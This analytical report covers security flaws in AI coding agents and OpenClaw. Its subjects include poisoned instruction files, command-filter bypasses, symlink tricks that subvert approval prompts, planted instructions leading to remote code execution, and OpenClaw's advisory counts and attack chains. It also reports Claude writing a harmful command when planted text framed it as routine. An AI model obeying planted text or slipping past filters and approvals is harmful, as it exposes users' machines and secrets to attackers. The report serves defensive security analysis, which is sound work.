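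In OpenAI's workflow, Codex ran twice in the same workspace. During the first run, an attacker's text could change AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for the agent. The second run had more privileges and loaded that file as trusted. A sandbox with a list of protected paths did not prevent this, because the attack used a file that both runs could access.

OpenAI separated the two runs into isolated jobs and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. Witts wrote on 6 August 2026 that the vendors had patched all of the vulnerabilities. On the same day, *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported the researchers' caveat that other organisations with similar multi-stage workflows might still be vulnerable. OpenAI's change to its own repository could not fix those workflows.

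### Paying for each bypass

Anthropic paid Meged a bounty in each round. He thinks it was right to pay and says the company treated him well, but he objects that a bounty puts a price on one specific bug. If the same researcher keeps breaking the same boundary in different ways, each payment and patch can mark a case as closed while the underlying exposure remains. He prefers Google's approach because Google described its change as an "Update to the Trust Model".

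Meged proposes that the harness check trust again at the point where it uses something. A command that only reads a file is safe if the output stays private, but it causes a leak if the next step posts the output on a public page. In his account, different parts of the harness handled the approval and the posting. Each step seemed reasonable on its own, but nothing checked the combination.

His findings count as one flaw or several depending on how broadly one states the rule. If the rule is that no secret may leave the workflow, all three findings broke it, and secrets could still get out after the first two patches. If the rule is only that the command checker must interpret an option the same way as the program receiving it, Anthropic may have fully fixed the flaw each time. The broad rule is closer to what a customer cares about, but it is much harder to test because almost any action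 that leaves a trace outside the workflow could carry a secret, as the download counts did.

Despite Meged's criticism, separate payments give researchers a reason to examine the next patch. A vendor could keep paying for each bypass but review the whole boundary after a second bypass there. It could also publish how the bypasses are connected. Underhill reports that Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure process before the final finding received a CVE identifier. Someone reading only that medium-severity entry would probably not realize that it was the last in a series of findings.

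### Are agents worse than other software?

Incomplete fixes were common long before agents. Qi and colleagues collected 25,113 CVE entries, published up to May 2025, that linked to patches in open-source software. They found 1,646 entries with more than one patch and read them to find out why. Many had a harmless explanation, such as a developer applying the same fix to several supported versions. But 641 entries, about 2.6% of the 25,113, involved an incomplete fix, and 119 involved a patch that introduced a new bug.

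The 2.6% rate is an unreliable baseline for agents because the researchers counted patches listed under one CVE entry. They would miss a case like PraisonAI's, where the second path received its own entry. Such cases may have become more common. The researchers found no entry after 2020 in which the first patch had created a new vulnerability, and they link this to stronger encouragement to assign separate identifiers. Vendors also fix some flaws without announcing them.

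The figure may exaggerate the danger to users, though. The study gives the time between the first and last patch for 518 of the incomplete fixes, and in 336 of them it was less than a day. Some of those later patches probably arrived before anyone had installed the first. But in 37 cases the gap was at least 30 days, long enough for an attacker to study the first patch and find what it missed.

The data do not separate agents from other programs, and most of the entries are older than today's agents. Still, agents may be harder to fix than other programs. A model can often reach the same file or network connection through several tools, so if one tool is blocked, an attacker can ask the model to use another. In OpenClaw, several layers make their own security checks, so developers have more checks to keep consistent. A harness also often has to judge what a command or a piece of text will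 do, which is harder than checking that a number is below a limit.

PraisonAI's mistake didn't depend on any of this. Its developers guarded two loading functions and overlooked another, which could happen in any large application. So far, the evidence suggests that incomplete fixes are an old software problem that agents share, and nobody has measured whether they are more common in agents than in other software.

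### Repairs written by AI

A repair can also introduce a new weakness. Surikov (2026) tested this in *Securing AI-Generated Code* with four Claude models. Each model wrote Python programs for 26 tasks that tend to produce insecure code, then revised the programs after a second AI check for weaknesses. Two scanners, which search code for known risky patterns without running it, examined the programs before and after the revisions.

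Of the 2,080 repairs in the experiment, 394 introduced at least one new type of finding. The rate ranged from 15% to 22%, depending on the model and the information it received. About seven in ten of those 394 repairs had a single new finding. The scanners' total findings still fell by 42% on average, and by 57% when the models also received the scanners' first results.

The scanners may flag code that an attacker cannot exploit. They also miss many mistakes in a program's logic, including some that let users do things they should not. Surikov did not check whether the repaired programs still worked. The study tested no agent products or patches for them, so its rate cannot be applied to the fixes that Anthropic or PraisonAI released. The rate also cannot be compared with the 119 harmful patches in the open-source study, because those were serious enough for developers to issue another patch.

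Replaying the reported attack would show a vendor whether an AI-written patch had stopped it, but could easily miss new weaknesses elsewhere in the same code. Scanning the code again after the repair, as Surikov did, would catch some of them.

### What it takes to test the invariant

In PraisonAI, one extra test per release would have shown that version 4.6.31 still had the flaw. The positive control catches cases where an attack fails only because the test is broken. Running the tests on the packages that users download can also expose a wrong version number in an advisory.

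Developers can't close a second path to the same flaw until somebody finds it, and older automated tools are poor at finding it. Qi and colleagues tested seven models trained to recognise vulnerable code on cases where the first patch had been incomplete. None classified even half of the samples correctly. Five recognised less than 14% of the code that was still vulnerable, and the other two wrongly flagged more than half of the properly repaired code. A tool that looks for copies of known vulnerable code did better, but found only about 52% of the other locations that needed a patch, compared with 90% in its original evaluation. The researchers left out large language models, whose training data might have included the answers, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

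Reading the code does not always show whether a flaw was fixed. While choosing cases, Garware found that the function named in an advisory for the framework LlamaIndex was identical in the releases before and after the supposed fix. Garware could not tell whether the developers had failed to fix the flaw or had fixed it in another part of the program, and left the case out.

The tester has to write a harmless attack and a control for each path, and Garware did not measure how long this took. If an agent has 12 ways to write a file, a full check of the workspace rule needs 12 attacks and 12 controls, and a new feature may add another path. Once written, the tests take little effort to repeat, but they cover only the paths that somebody has found. The vendor can reduce the work by sending every file operation through one shared check, but it must then make sure that no tool bypasses that check.

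## Why do separate agent products have the same flaws?

Two agent products can have the same flaw because one contains the other's code, their makers followed the same design convention, or their makers made the same mistake independently. If the products share only a convention, each vendor has to change its own design, and vendors will keep releasing new products with the flaw until the convention changes.

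If the same attack works in two products and one company built on the other's code, copied code is the likely cause. If the code differs but the products trust the same things, a shared convention is the more likely cause, particularly if they also use the same standards or file names. Security gaps that vary from product to product suggest that each team wrote its own code. These signs can mislead, because outsiders seldom know how a team arrived at its design.

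### Code that arrives with its flaws

In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent. Google based it on the code of Windsurf, a similar editor, after paying about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence. Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf in May, so he checked Antigravity for the same flaws about a week after its release.

Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five weaknesses. Rehberger traces two of them, both ways of stealing data, to Windsurf. One used a tool that could open web addresses without the user's approval, and the other used images that the editor loaded from outside sites. In both demonstrations, planted text led the agent to read a file of secrets and send its contents to an attacker. Rehberger does not report comparing the two products' source code, but the licence makes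 copying by far the most likely explanation for the shared flaws. After researchers began reporting problems, Google listed them publicly as known issues and said it was working on fixes.

Antigravity also inherited a weakness from Google's Gemini model. Gemini followed instructions written in invisible characters, which a developer could not spot by reviewing the file. Rehberger first reported this when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, and he says Google had not fixed it in the model or its API. Other products that use Gemini could have the same flaw even if they share no code with Antigravity.

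A 2025 study by Lee and colleagues found a similar dependence on a supplier. Anthropic's API did not check whether the agent had offered the tool a model requested, while the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did. An agent that relied on Anthropic's API for this check could run a tool it had never offered the model.

Copied code can also miss later fixes. The editors Cursor and Windsurf are both built on Microsoft's VS Code, which includes the browser engine Chromium. In October 2025, OX Security, a firm that sells code security, reported in *Forked and Forgotten* that both editors had last updated Chromium in March, and that at least 94 Chromium vulnerabilities had been publicly recorded since then. According to another of the firm's posts, both editors were six major Chromium releases behind, while VS Code was up to date.

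OX's attack on one of these vulnerabilities worked on old versions of VS Code and on the latest Cursor and Windsurf, but failed on the current VS Code. This is strong evidence that the outdated copy was the cause. The attack only crashed the editor, though OX argues that the same vulnerability could let an attacker run code. Cursor answered that users crashing their own editor was out of scope, and Windsurf had not replied when OX published its findings. OX did not test the other 93 vulnerabilities, so some may be impossible to exploit in these editors.

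### Do OpenClaw's variants inherit its flaws?

Several Chinese companies have built products on OpenClaw, so a flaw in its code could spread widely. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five of these products, including Tencent's QClaw and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw. The tests covered 205 cases in 13 categories, from gathering information about a network to stealing passwords and disrupting a business.

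All six products carried out a substantial share of the attacks. On average, more than 65% of the attempts to gather information about a system succeeded. These requests are hard to refuse because an administrator might make the same ones for legitimate reasons.

The products differed in other categories, even when they used the same model. With Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw succeeded in 8.33% of the tests of spreading to other machines, compared with 66.67% for KimiClaw. A flaw in the shared code should affect both products, so it would not explain this gap by itself. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the framework around the model, such as how KimiClaw connects tools and continues through several steps. The comparison may rest on few tests, since the two percentages would fit a category of 12 cases, with one success for OpenClaw and eight for KimiClaw.

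These figures measure how often the agents completed harmful tasks. They are evidence that OpenClaw and its variants have similar risks, but not that the variants inherited particular flaws from OpenClaw's code. To find out whether they did, a researcher could take a flaw that OpenClaw has already repaired, test each variant for it and check which release of OpenClaw the variant contains.

### Why a command filter and a shell disagree

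Many products share the flaw of command filtering without any sign of shared code. When an agent runs a command, the harness usually passes a line of text to a shell, the program that interprets commands and starts other programs. Many harnesses first compare that line with a list of forbidden or permitted commands.

Before running a line, the shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any commands nested inside the line and inserts their output. A filter that checks the text before these steps may approve one command while the shell runs another.

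Suppose a filter blocks any command that mentions a folder called "private". A user could store that name in a variable and use the variable in the command instead. The text that the filter checks would not contain "private", but the shell would replace the variable with the folder's name before running the command.

Even a filter that interprets the command line correctly can fail, because some ordinary programs can delete files or start other programs when given a particular option. The filter therefore has to account for what each permitted program can do, including through rarely used features.

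### IBM's tests of two proprietary agents

Companies with strict coding standards and formal security reviews might seem likely to avoid such mistakes. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that a team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on two unnamed proprietary agent products.

The first was an assistant that examined bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. IBM's team received the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and access to a copy running in an isolated cloud environment. The researchers say this access sped up their work but was not essential, because a determined attacker could learn much the same from the assistant's behaviour. The assistant also posted detailed feedback when an attack failed, so an attacker could practise on their own repository.

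The developers had built the assistant's allowlist from commands it often used in benchmark tests. They left out commands they considered dangerous and banned certain options for the rest. But two of the permitted programs could start other programs through lesser-known features. The team planted instructions in a bug report and was able to run code remotely on the assistant's servers. From there, the team could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories using the service.

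Eykholt and colleagues say in one passage that the filter uses software libraries to parse commands, and in another that it relies on exact string matching. Whichever description is correct, parsing would not have solved the problem, because the developers had allowed programs without accounting for everything those programs could do.

The assistant started work only after a repository's owner had tagged a bug report, so the developers argued that the owner was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could hide instructions in text that the assistant received and GitHub did not display, so an owner could read the whole report on screen and still miss them. The argument would be weak even if the instructions were visible, because an owner who wants a bug fixed has not agreed to let a stranger run programs. Nor can one owner consent on behalf of the company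 hosting the assistant, or of the other customers whose code it stores.

The second product was a platform where customers could build their own chatbot agents. The researchers tested it as an ordinary customer. Customers could run any Python code, so the danger depended on how well the platform isolated that code. The code could connect freely to outside addresses, and its environment contained certificates and details of internal services. Some data remained between runs, so one customer might have been able to see another's files. The developers had assumed that cloud infrastructure that already hosted ordinary applications would be secure enough for agents too.

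The two tests show that closed development and formal reviews did not prevent these flaws, but they cannot show how common the flaws are. Eykholt and colleagues add that companies often base proprietary agents on open-source ones, copying the code or imitating the design. For example, the GitHub assistant's tools for browsing files resembled those of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The resemblance is consistent with a shared convention, but it does not show where the command filter came from.

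### GuardFall and the agent that passed

Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, published on 30 June 2026, examined command protection in 11 open-source agents. Adversa, which sells AI security, first found a way around the filter in Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, then tried the same kinds of disguised command on ten other popular agents. It ran each agent's own filter code directly where possible, and also tested complete agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model.

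Ten of the 11 failed in at least one configuration, but for different reasons:

| Main protection | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that matches the command's raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Almost all disguised commands passed |
| Filter that first divides the command into parts | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | 2 of 13 passed in Cline and 4 of 18 in Roo-Code |
| User's approval, with no filter | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once commands ran automatically |
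| Container that isolates commands | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected by default, but not in local mode |
| Filter that asks when a command is unclear | Continue | None of 21 passed without approval |

The ten agents that failed were less alike than the total makes them look. Only five had a filter that let disguised commands through. OpenHands and SWE-agent protected the user's computer unless someone switched off the container, which Adversa says people often do on automated systems.

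An attack also worked only if the model wrote the harmful command and the harness ran it without a person's approval. Claude refused a direct request to do damage, but wrote the same command when planted text presented it as part of a routine job. The survey does not measure how often this would work in ordinary use, and it records no replies from the projects.

Continue's filter works in five steps:

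1. It divides the command into the same parts as the shell would, so misplaced quotation marks no longer hide a program's name.
2. If the command contains a variable, it asks the user for approval.
3. It checks nested commands separately and never treats the whole line as safer than a command inside it.
4. It asks for approval when one program would pass text to another that could run it as code.
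5. It compares the command with a list of destructive actions, which it blocks even if the user's settings allow them.

Continue asks the user when a command's text leaves the outcome unclear, so it does not have to predict everything the shell will do. In the default mode of its editor extension, it blocked or asked about all 24 commands in Adversa's live test.

This protection depends on a person answering the requests for approval. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that ignores them, and in that mode 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run. The other six were on the list of destructive actions and stayed blocked. Continue can also miss commands nested inside quoted text and unusual options that make an ordinary program destructive. IBM's team had exploited a similar gap in the GitHub assistant.

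The filter also prompts the user about many harmless commands, such as one that uses a variable for the user's home folder. Adversa acknowledges that these interruptions encourage people to turn on the automatic mode. Continue's approach is safer than matching raw text, but it makes more work for the user.

Adversa calls text filtering a dangerous convention, but its evidence gives little reason to suspect copied code, because the filters worked differently. Hermes checked commands against about 30 patterns, while opencode first analysed the command's structure and then matched the text of each part. The teams may have followed a shared convention, but a text filter is also an obvious idea that they could have had independently. The survey doesn't provide enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

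### What the gaps in eight filters suggest

Lee and colleagues' 2025 study allows a closer comparison because it tabulates which special characters each agent checked. Six of the 15 issues it lists concerned command parsing or an allowlist.

Two of the eight agents asked the user about any command with special characters, and two did not parse commands at all. The other four checked commands incompletely. Three overlooked line breaks, which a shell can treat as the start of a new command. The fourth caught line breaks but missed one way of nesting a command inside another.

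These differences suggest that the vendors did not all copy the same faulty filter. However, two of the three agents that missed line breaks had identical results for every type of character in the table. The products are anonymous, so readers cannot check whether those two share code.

Vendors had fixed two of the 15 issues, both in command parsing, and assigned them CVE identifiers. The study's list excludes other reports that vendors had rejected as intended behaviour.

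### Approving one file and changing another

Asking the user for approval, as Continue does, helps only if the request describes the action accurately. In *SymJack*, Utevsky (2026), a researcher at Adversa AI, shows how coding agents from five vendors could ask for approval to write one file and then change another.

In the attack, a developer opens a malicious project whose instruction file leads the agent to ask permission to copy what looks like a video into a documentation folder. The destination is a symbolic link to the agent's own settings, so if the developer approves, the copy overwrites them. The new settings name a helper program that starts when the developer next opens the agent, which gives the attacker remote code execution. On an automated system that approves actions by itself, the attack may not need a person's approval.

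The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity CLI, Cursor's command-line agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI and xAI's Grok Build. Utevsky attributes this to four design choices the products shared. They trusted a project's instruction file, let shell commands bypass the checks on their file tools, showed the text of a command instead of its effect, and started helper programs from a settings file.

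The helper programs are the clearest evidence of a copied convention. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Grok Build all look for them in an identically named project file. Adversa had already exploited this arrangement in an attack called TrustFall. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI all started a project's helpers once the user agreed to trust its folder. The agents' add-ons show a similar pattern. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported one plugin flaw that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

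The year before, Lee and colleagues had found that most of the agents they examined mishandled links. Developers could still have made this mistake independently, because programmers can easily overlook links in any software that writes files.

The vendors' positions below are as of 26 May 2026, when Utevsky published the report:

- **Anthropic** rejected the report as out of scope. Its rules exclude symbolic links used to get around approvals, and it holds users responsible for the contents of folders they trust. It nevertheless added warnings in version 2.1.129. Utevsky says the new version shows a file's real destination, but his detailed comparison shows that a warning about one project settings file still named only the link.
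- **Google** declined to treat the issue as a vulnerability because the user has to download the malicious project and approve the command.
- **Cursor** closed the report as a duplicate of an earlier one about symbolic links.
- **GitHub and xAI** had not replied. Copilot CLI did warn about links leading outside the project, but did not show where they led.

Google and Anthropic are partly right, because a developer who runs code from a malicious project can be attacked without any agent. But developers often open an unfamiliar project to find out whether it is safe to run. When they choose to trust the folder as a whole, they also don't learn that copying a video will change the agent's settings.

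### A settings folder that any user could create

*CVE-2026-35603* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026), from the security-testing company Cymulate, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI that does not involve the language model. All four tools looked for settings under ProgramData, a Windows folder for settings that apply to every user of a computer. Ordinary users can create new folders there, and none of the tools created its own folder during installation and restricted who could write to it.

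Someone with an ordinary account could therefore create the missing folder and add settings that ran a command whenever another person used the tool. The command would run with that person's access, so an attacker could gain control of the computer if an administrator opened the tool. In Codex, the settings could also turn off the sandbox and all approvals. The attacker needed an account on the computer or malicious software already running there, so the flaw matters most on shared computers.

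The best explanation for the unprotected folders is that each tool's developers made the same mistake independently. Each tool used its own folder and settings file, and developers of other Windows software have long had to guard against the same problem. But the consequences also depended on a shared design, because all four tools could run commands automatically in response to routine events. Without that feature, false settings might have done much less damage.

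Kalendarov and colleagues reported the flaw to Anthropic on 5 January 2026. Anthropic moved the settings to a protected folder, warned affected business customers before the change and assigned the CVE. The researchers tested the new version and confirmed the fix.

That did not help the other three tools, whose vendors had not fixed the flaw as of 17 June 2026. Cursor had not formally responded in more than five months. OpenAI's bug-bounty program had reproduced the problem but marked it "Unresolved", with no date for a fix. Google said it would address the problem by updating its documentation.

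## What do OpenClaw's hundreds of security advisories show?

OpenClaw's advisories show that its developers confirmed hundreds of flaws within a few months, and that many came from a few repeated mistakes. They do not show whether the number of open flaws was rising or falling, because the number of advisories also goes up when more people look for flaws.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger started it as an experiment and released it as Clawdbot in November 2025. He renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on 29 January. Within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Steinberger joined OpenAI in mid-February, and the project began moving to a foundation that OpenAI supports.

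### From a message to a command

Suppose a user sends OpenClaw a Telegram message asking it to tidy a folder. The request passes through these parts:

1. The Telegram adapter receives the message and checks the sender against an allowlist. OpenClaw has a separate adapter for each messaging service.
2. The gateway, the central program that connects all the other parts, puts the message in a queue.
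3. The agent runtime adds the conversation history and any installed skills to the prompt, then queries a language model.
4. If the model requests a command, the gateway sends it to a program on the user's computer. That program compares the command with another allowlist and looks up earlier approvals.
5. The command runs either in a container, which is a kind of sandbox, or directly on the computer with the user's own access.

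### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted the 470 advisories dated between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of OpenClaw they affected. The advisories came in three waves: 73 by 16 February; another 150 in the rest of that month, while developers were still merging the first repairs; and 247 from March to mid-April.

The first wave of advisories probably came from more than one team, although the researchers describe it as a coordinated audit. In mid-February, Fort reported in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the security firm AISLE had spent a couple of weeks searching the code on its own initiative, and that its AI system had found 15 vulnerabilities.

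| Part of OpenClaw | February snapshot | Mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 |
| Messaging adapters | 35 | 119 |
| Command filter and approvals | 46 | 77 |
| Tools, including files and browser | 40 | 69 |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Skills and plugins | 7 | 28 |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 |
| Three other interfaces | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **190** | **470** |

The command filter had the most advisories in February but ranked third by April, even though its count had grown. The gateway had the most in April, with 121, of which 54 were rated high or critical. These shifts could reflect changes in the code, but researchers may also have moved from the filter to parts that nobody had examined closely.

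Suwansathit and colleagues trace the flaws to developers writing each part as if everything it received came from a trusted source, and to the lack of a single check that followed a request from beginning to end. For example, among 30 advisories about files and processes, eight involved ways to escape a permitted folder, and seven involved size limits that OpenClaw checked only after setting aside the memory.

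Much of this analysis still uses the February counts. For example, the researchers break down the causes of 35 adapter advisories but not of the 84 that arrived later. Their account of the causes is therefore better supported for the early advisories than for the full set.

### One assumption, many bypasses

OpenClaw's command filters, like those in other agents, were built on the assumption that a command's text reveals what the command will do. Between 22 and 24 February, developers patched three cases where this assumption failed, treating each as a separate bug.

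One flaw involved line breaks. A shell can join two lines into one, and the joined text may contain a nested command. The filter parsed the line break incorrectly and didn't detect the nested command.

Another flaw involved programs that bundle many small tools, including a shell, and pick one according to the first word they receive. If a user chose to always allow a command that used the bundled shell, OpenClaw saved the approval for the whole program. After that, the program could run any other shell command without OpenClaw asking the user. The developers had to write a new module to fix this because the old code could not recognise such programs.

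In the remaining bug, the filter blocked a dangerous option by its full name but let through shortened forms, which many programs also accept.

An advisory in GitLab's database describes another case, in which OpenClaw allowed a few programs to run on the assumption that they would only process text passed to them. The filter checked each command before the shell expanded wildcards and variables, so a command could pass the check and still make one of these programs read files from the disk.

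Each patch corrected an error but left the assumption in place. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that OpenClaw could start approved programs directly, without a shell. That would deal with line breaks, wildcards and variables, but it would not be enough for bundled tools or dangerous options, because the program itself interprets those.

The researchers attribute the large family of filter bypasses to this one assumption, though they examine only three in detail. Some of the flaws affected few people. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* (2026), one existed only if the owner had added a particular sorting program to the allowlist.

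### Names that anyone could take

Many messaging services give each user a permanent identifier and a name that the user can change. In 13 of the 35 early advisories about messaging adapters, OpenClaw made the simpler mistake of accepting the changeable name as proof of identity.

On Nextcloud Talk, for example, an owner might add "alice" to the allowlist to authorize the account with that permanent ID. Anyone else on the server could then change their display name to "alice" and give the assistant orders. On Telegram, if a trusted contact gave up their username, whoever claimed it next would inherit the contact's access.

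The developers had deliberately supported usernames in allowlists for convenience, and one of the automated tests for Telegram checked that OpenClaw accepted messages from an allowed username. When they fixed the flaw, they reversed the test so that it passes only if OpenClaw blocks the message. They also wrote a tool that replaces the usernames in existing allowlists with permanent numeric IDs, so that owners' trusted contacts would not be locked out.

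The account by Suwansathit and colleagues implies that about 12 of the 15 adapters OpenClaw had at the time contained this error. Ten other advisories concerned adapters that did not properly verify that a message came from the messaging service. The remaining 12 concerned leaked credentials or unchecked content passed to the model.

These adapters belonged to one project, so they could have shared an identity check. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that such a check would have prevented all 13 flaws. It would have helped, but someone would still have had to specify which field identifies the sender on each service.

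A later flaw shows how that can go wrong. According to a record in NixOS's security tracker, OpenClaw versions from 2026.3.22 until the fix in 2026.6.6 accepted a WhatsApp group's identifier where they should have required an approved sender. Using permanent identifiers would not have prevented this, because a group's identifier doesn't show which member wrote the message. Like the earlier flaws, this one broke the broad rule that only approved people may give the assistant orders, and it entered the code after the project had learned of the February cases.

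A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked*, claims that authorization errors recur each time OpenClaw adds a messaging service. The WhatsApp flaw fits that claim, but one case is not enough to establish it.

### How three weaknesses became one attack

An attack chain is a sequence of steps, each made possible by the one before, that ends in harm. Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed one from three fixes to OpenClaw.

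The gateway accepts commands from anyone who presents the right token, which works like a password. OpenClaw's tools could connect to any gateway address the model supplied, and they sent the token when they connected. If planted text led the model to supply an attacker's address, the attacker received the token.

The attacker could then use the token to connect to the user's real gateway as an operator. Operators could remotely change the list of approved commands, so the attacker could add a program to the list and have OpenClaw run it with the user's full access.

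Suwansathit and colleagues call this unauthenticated remote code execution because the attacker starts without a password or an account. The attacker still needs network access to the gateway and a model that obeys the planted text. The researchers worked out the chain from the code changes and do not report running it from start to finish. They count three advisories, each rated moderate or high, but their references list only two. One of those two covers two of the repairs.

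Any one of the three repairs would have broken this chain. But if the developers had stopped the tools from sending tokens to strangers and made no other repair, anyone who gained operator access another way could still have rewritten the approvals. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) describes one such way, a flaw called ClawJacked that let a malicious website guess its way into an OpenClaw assistant running on a visitor's computer. The firm Oasis Security found the flaw, and OpenClaw patched it on 26 February.

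Rating each flaw separately hides this danger. A function that lets operators edit approvals may seem only moderately risky to someone who assumes every operator is trustworthy. Suwansathit and colleagues propose a single checkpoint that evaluates where a request started, who is making it and exactly what it would do, but they did not build or test one.

### Could scanners have found the flaws?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at the University at Buffalo, built a larger dataset for *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* from all 602 advisories that OpenClaw had published by 15 May. They dropped 130 because they could not find the code change that fixed the flaw, and another 26 because the affected files contained no code their scanners could read. Of the remaining 446, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low. An appendix says that only 365 of the 602 had a usable link to a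 fix, which does not fit the main count, so the number of advisories lost at each stage is uncertain.

The researchers ran two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, on the code from just before each fix. They then wrote extra rules based on the 229 advisories published before April and tested them on the 217 published later. The table shows how many of the later flaws each scanner detected.

| Scanner | Standard rules | With the extra rules |
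|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Even combined, the scanners' standard rules detected only 31.3% of the later flaws. Zhang and colleagues explain that these rules are designed to catch mistakes typical of websites, while an agent does unusual things such as loading skills and putting folder names into prompts. Semgrep's standard rules missed all 15 flaws involving symbolic links, but it detected 13 of them with the extra rules.

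Both scanners did about as well on the later advisories as on the ones used to write the rules. The code behind the later flaws must therefore have been much like the code behind the earlier ones, which supports the view that OpenClaw's developers repeated a limited set of mistakes.

These detection rates come from a lenient test, however. A scanner received credit for any warning in a file that the fix had changed, even if the warning concerned something else, so rules that produce many warnings will score well. When the researchers scanned the entire OpenClaw codebase as of 5 June, each scanner produced more than 3,400 warnings. A reviewer examined 50 of them and found that only six matched the kind of mistake the rule described, and those six may not be exploitable.

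Some flaws leave little for a scanner to find. Code with an entry missing from a list of blocked items looks the same as code with a complete list. With the extra rules, Semgrep detected six of 16 such flaws and CodeQL detected eight.

OpenClaw runs both scanners on new code before accepting it, but with standard rules alone they would miss most flaws like those in this dataset. The project also has its own checks, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

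### Why the public totals differ

Published totals for OpenClaw range from about 100 to more than 1,300, mainly because people counted different things on different dates. The largest totals include every report submitted. In its post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, the OpenClaw project counted 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which it had published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. In an undated talk, *State of the Claw*, Steinberger gave a total of 1,142 reports, of which roughly 469 were published.

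The smaller totals often count CVE entries. Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* lists 401, for example.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Over 255 | Published advisories | Ristig and Hill |
| 15 April | 470 | Published advisories | Suwansathit and colleagues |
| Probably April | 1,142 | All reports | Steinberger |
| 30 April | 1,309 | All reports | OpenClaw |
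| 15 May | 602 | Published advisories | Zhang and colleagues |
| About May | 433 | CVE entries | flyingpenguin |
| About early June | 401 | CVE entries | Radical Notion |

The counts of published advisories are consistent, rising from 470 in mid-April to 535 at the end of April and 602 in mid-May. Suwansathit and colleagues describe their 470 as "filed", but that number almost exactly matches the published total in Steinberger's talk, so they were evidently counting published advisories too.

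Ristig and Hill explain that the CVE totals are lower because OpenClaw published advisories faster than the CVE system could assign identifiers. The two CVE totals also differ, possibly because Radical Notion counts only entries for one OpenClaw software package. Databases may also list duplicates, and Corgea's page includes several entries marked "Duplicate Advisory". That page shows a total of exactly 100, which may be the most it can display. A similar limit might also explain the figure of somewhat over 100 that *ASTELD* took from public trackers, but this is a guess.

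Many companies use CVE identifiers to find out which of their programs need updates, so a flaw with an advisory but no CVE identifier may never appear in their reports. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw advisory wave exposes a growing split between GitHub and CVE tracking* adds that GitHub's automatic alerts do not cover advisories that GitHub has not reviewed. The security engineer Jerry Gamblin built a public tracker that compares the different lists of flaws and updates every hour.

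The project's own judgement also affects the totals. OpenClaw says many invalid reports described intended behaviour, such as an agent running commands or a plugin running code. Of 109 reports marked critical, it published only 14. The examples it gives of dismissed reports sound weak, but outsiders cannot read the closed reports to check whether the project also rejected real flaws.

### Do more advisories mean more flaws?

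OpenClaw published about four advisories a day in the first wave, more than 12 a day in late February and about five a day from March to mid-April. From then until mid-May, the rate stayed a little above four a day. A sudden influx of researchers explains the February peak more easily than developers writing flaws three times as fast. AISLE's search is one sign of researchers' interest in OpenClaw. OpenClaw also says researchers treat each CVE entry against it as a career trophy.

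By the end of April, OpenClaw was saying that new reports had dropped significantly, and the figures offer some support for this. In his talk, Steinberger gave an average of 16.6 reports a day. If the talk was in mid-April, as the published total suggests, the average over the next two weeks was about 11. But the number of advisories published per day hardly changed between mid-April and mid-May, so the drop may have been mostly in invalid reports.

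To tell whether flaws were building up, a researcher would need to know when each one was introduced into the code and when it was removed. Advisories give reasonable dates for removal but seldom for introduction.

The published list of 247 advisories in the third wave would look the same whether the flaws were old or new. If all of them had been in OpenClaw since January, each repair reduced the number of open flaws, and the long list was good news. If developers had introduced all of them in March, the repairs only returned the number to its earlier level.

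Dates of introduction would be incomplete evidence, because only discovered flaws can be dated. Researchers have also had less time to find recent flaws, so new code can look safer than it is. To distinguish an increase in flaws from an increase in scrutiny, the same team could search several releases, using the same methods and spending the same amount of time on each. Measuring the effect of better disclosure would require the date of every report, including rejected ones, and the date of any advisory that followed.

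Neither dataset provides all this. Suwansathit and colleagues tracked when advisories appeared and which part of OpenClaw they affected. Zhang and colleagues also recorded the code change that fixed each flaw, which shows when the flaw was removed but not when it began. They downloaded the range of affected versions for each advisory but did not use it to measure how long flaws had lasted.

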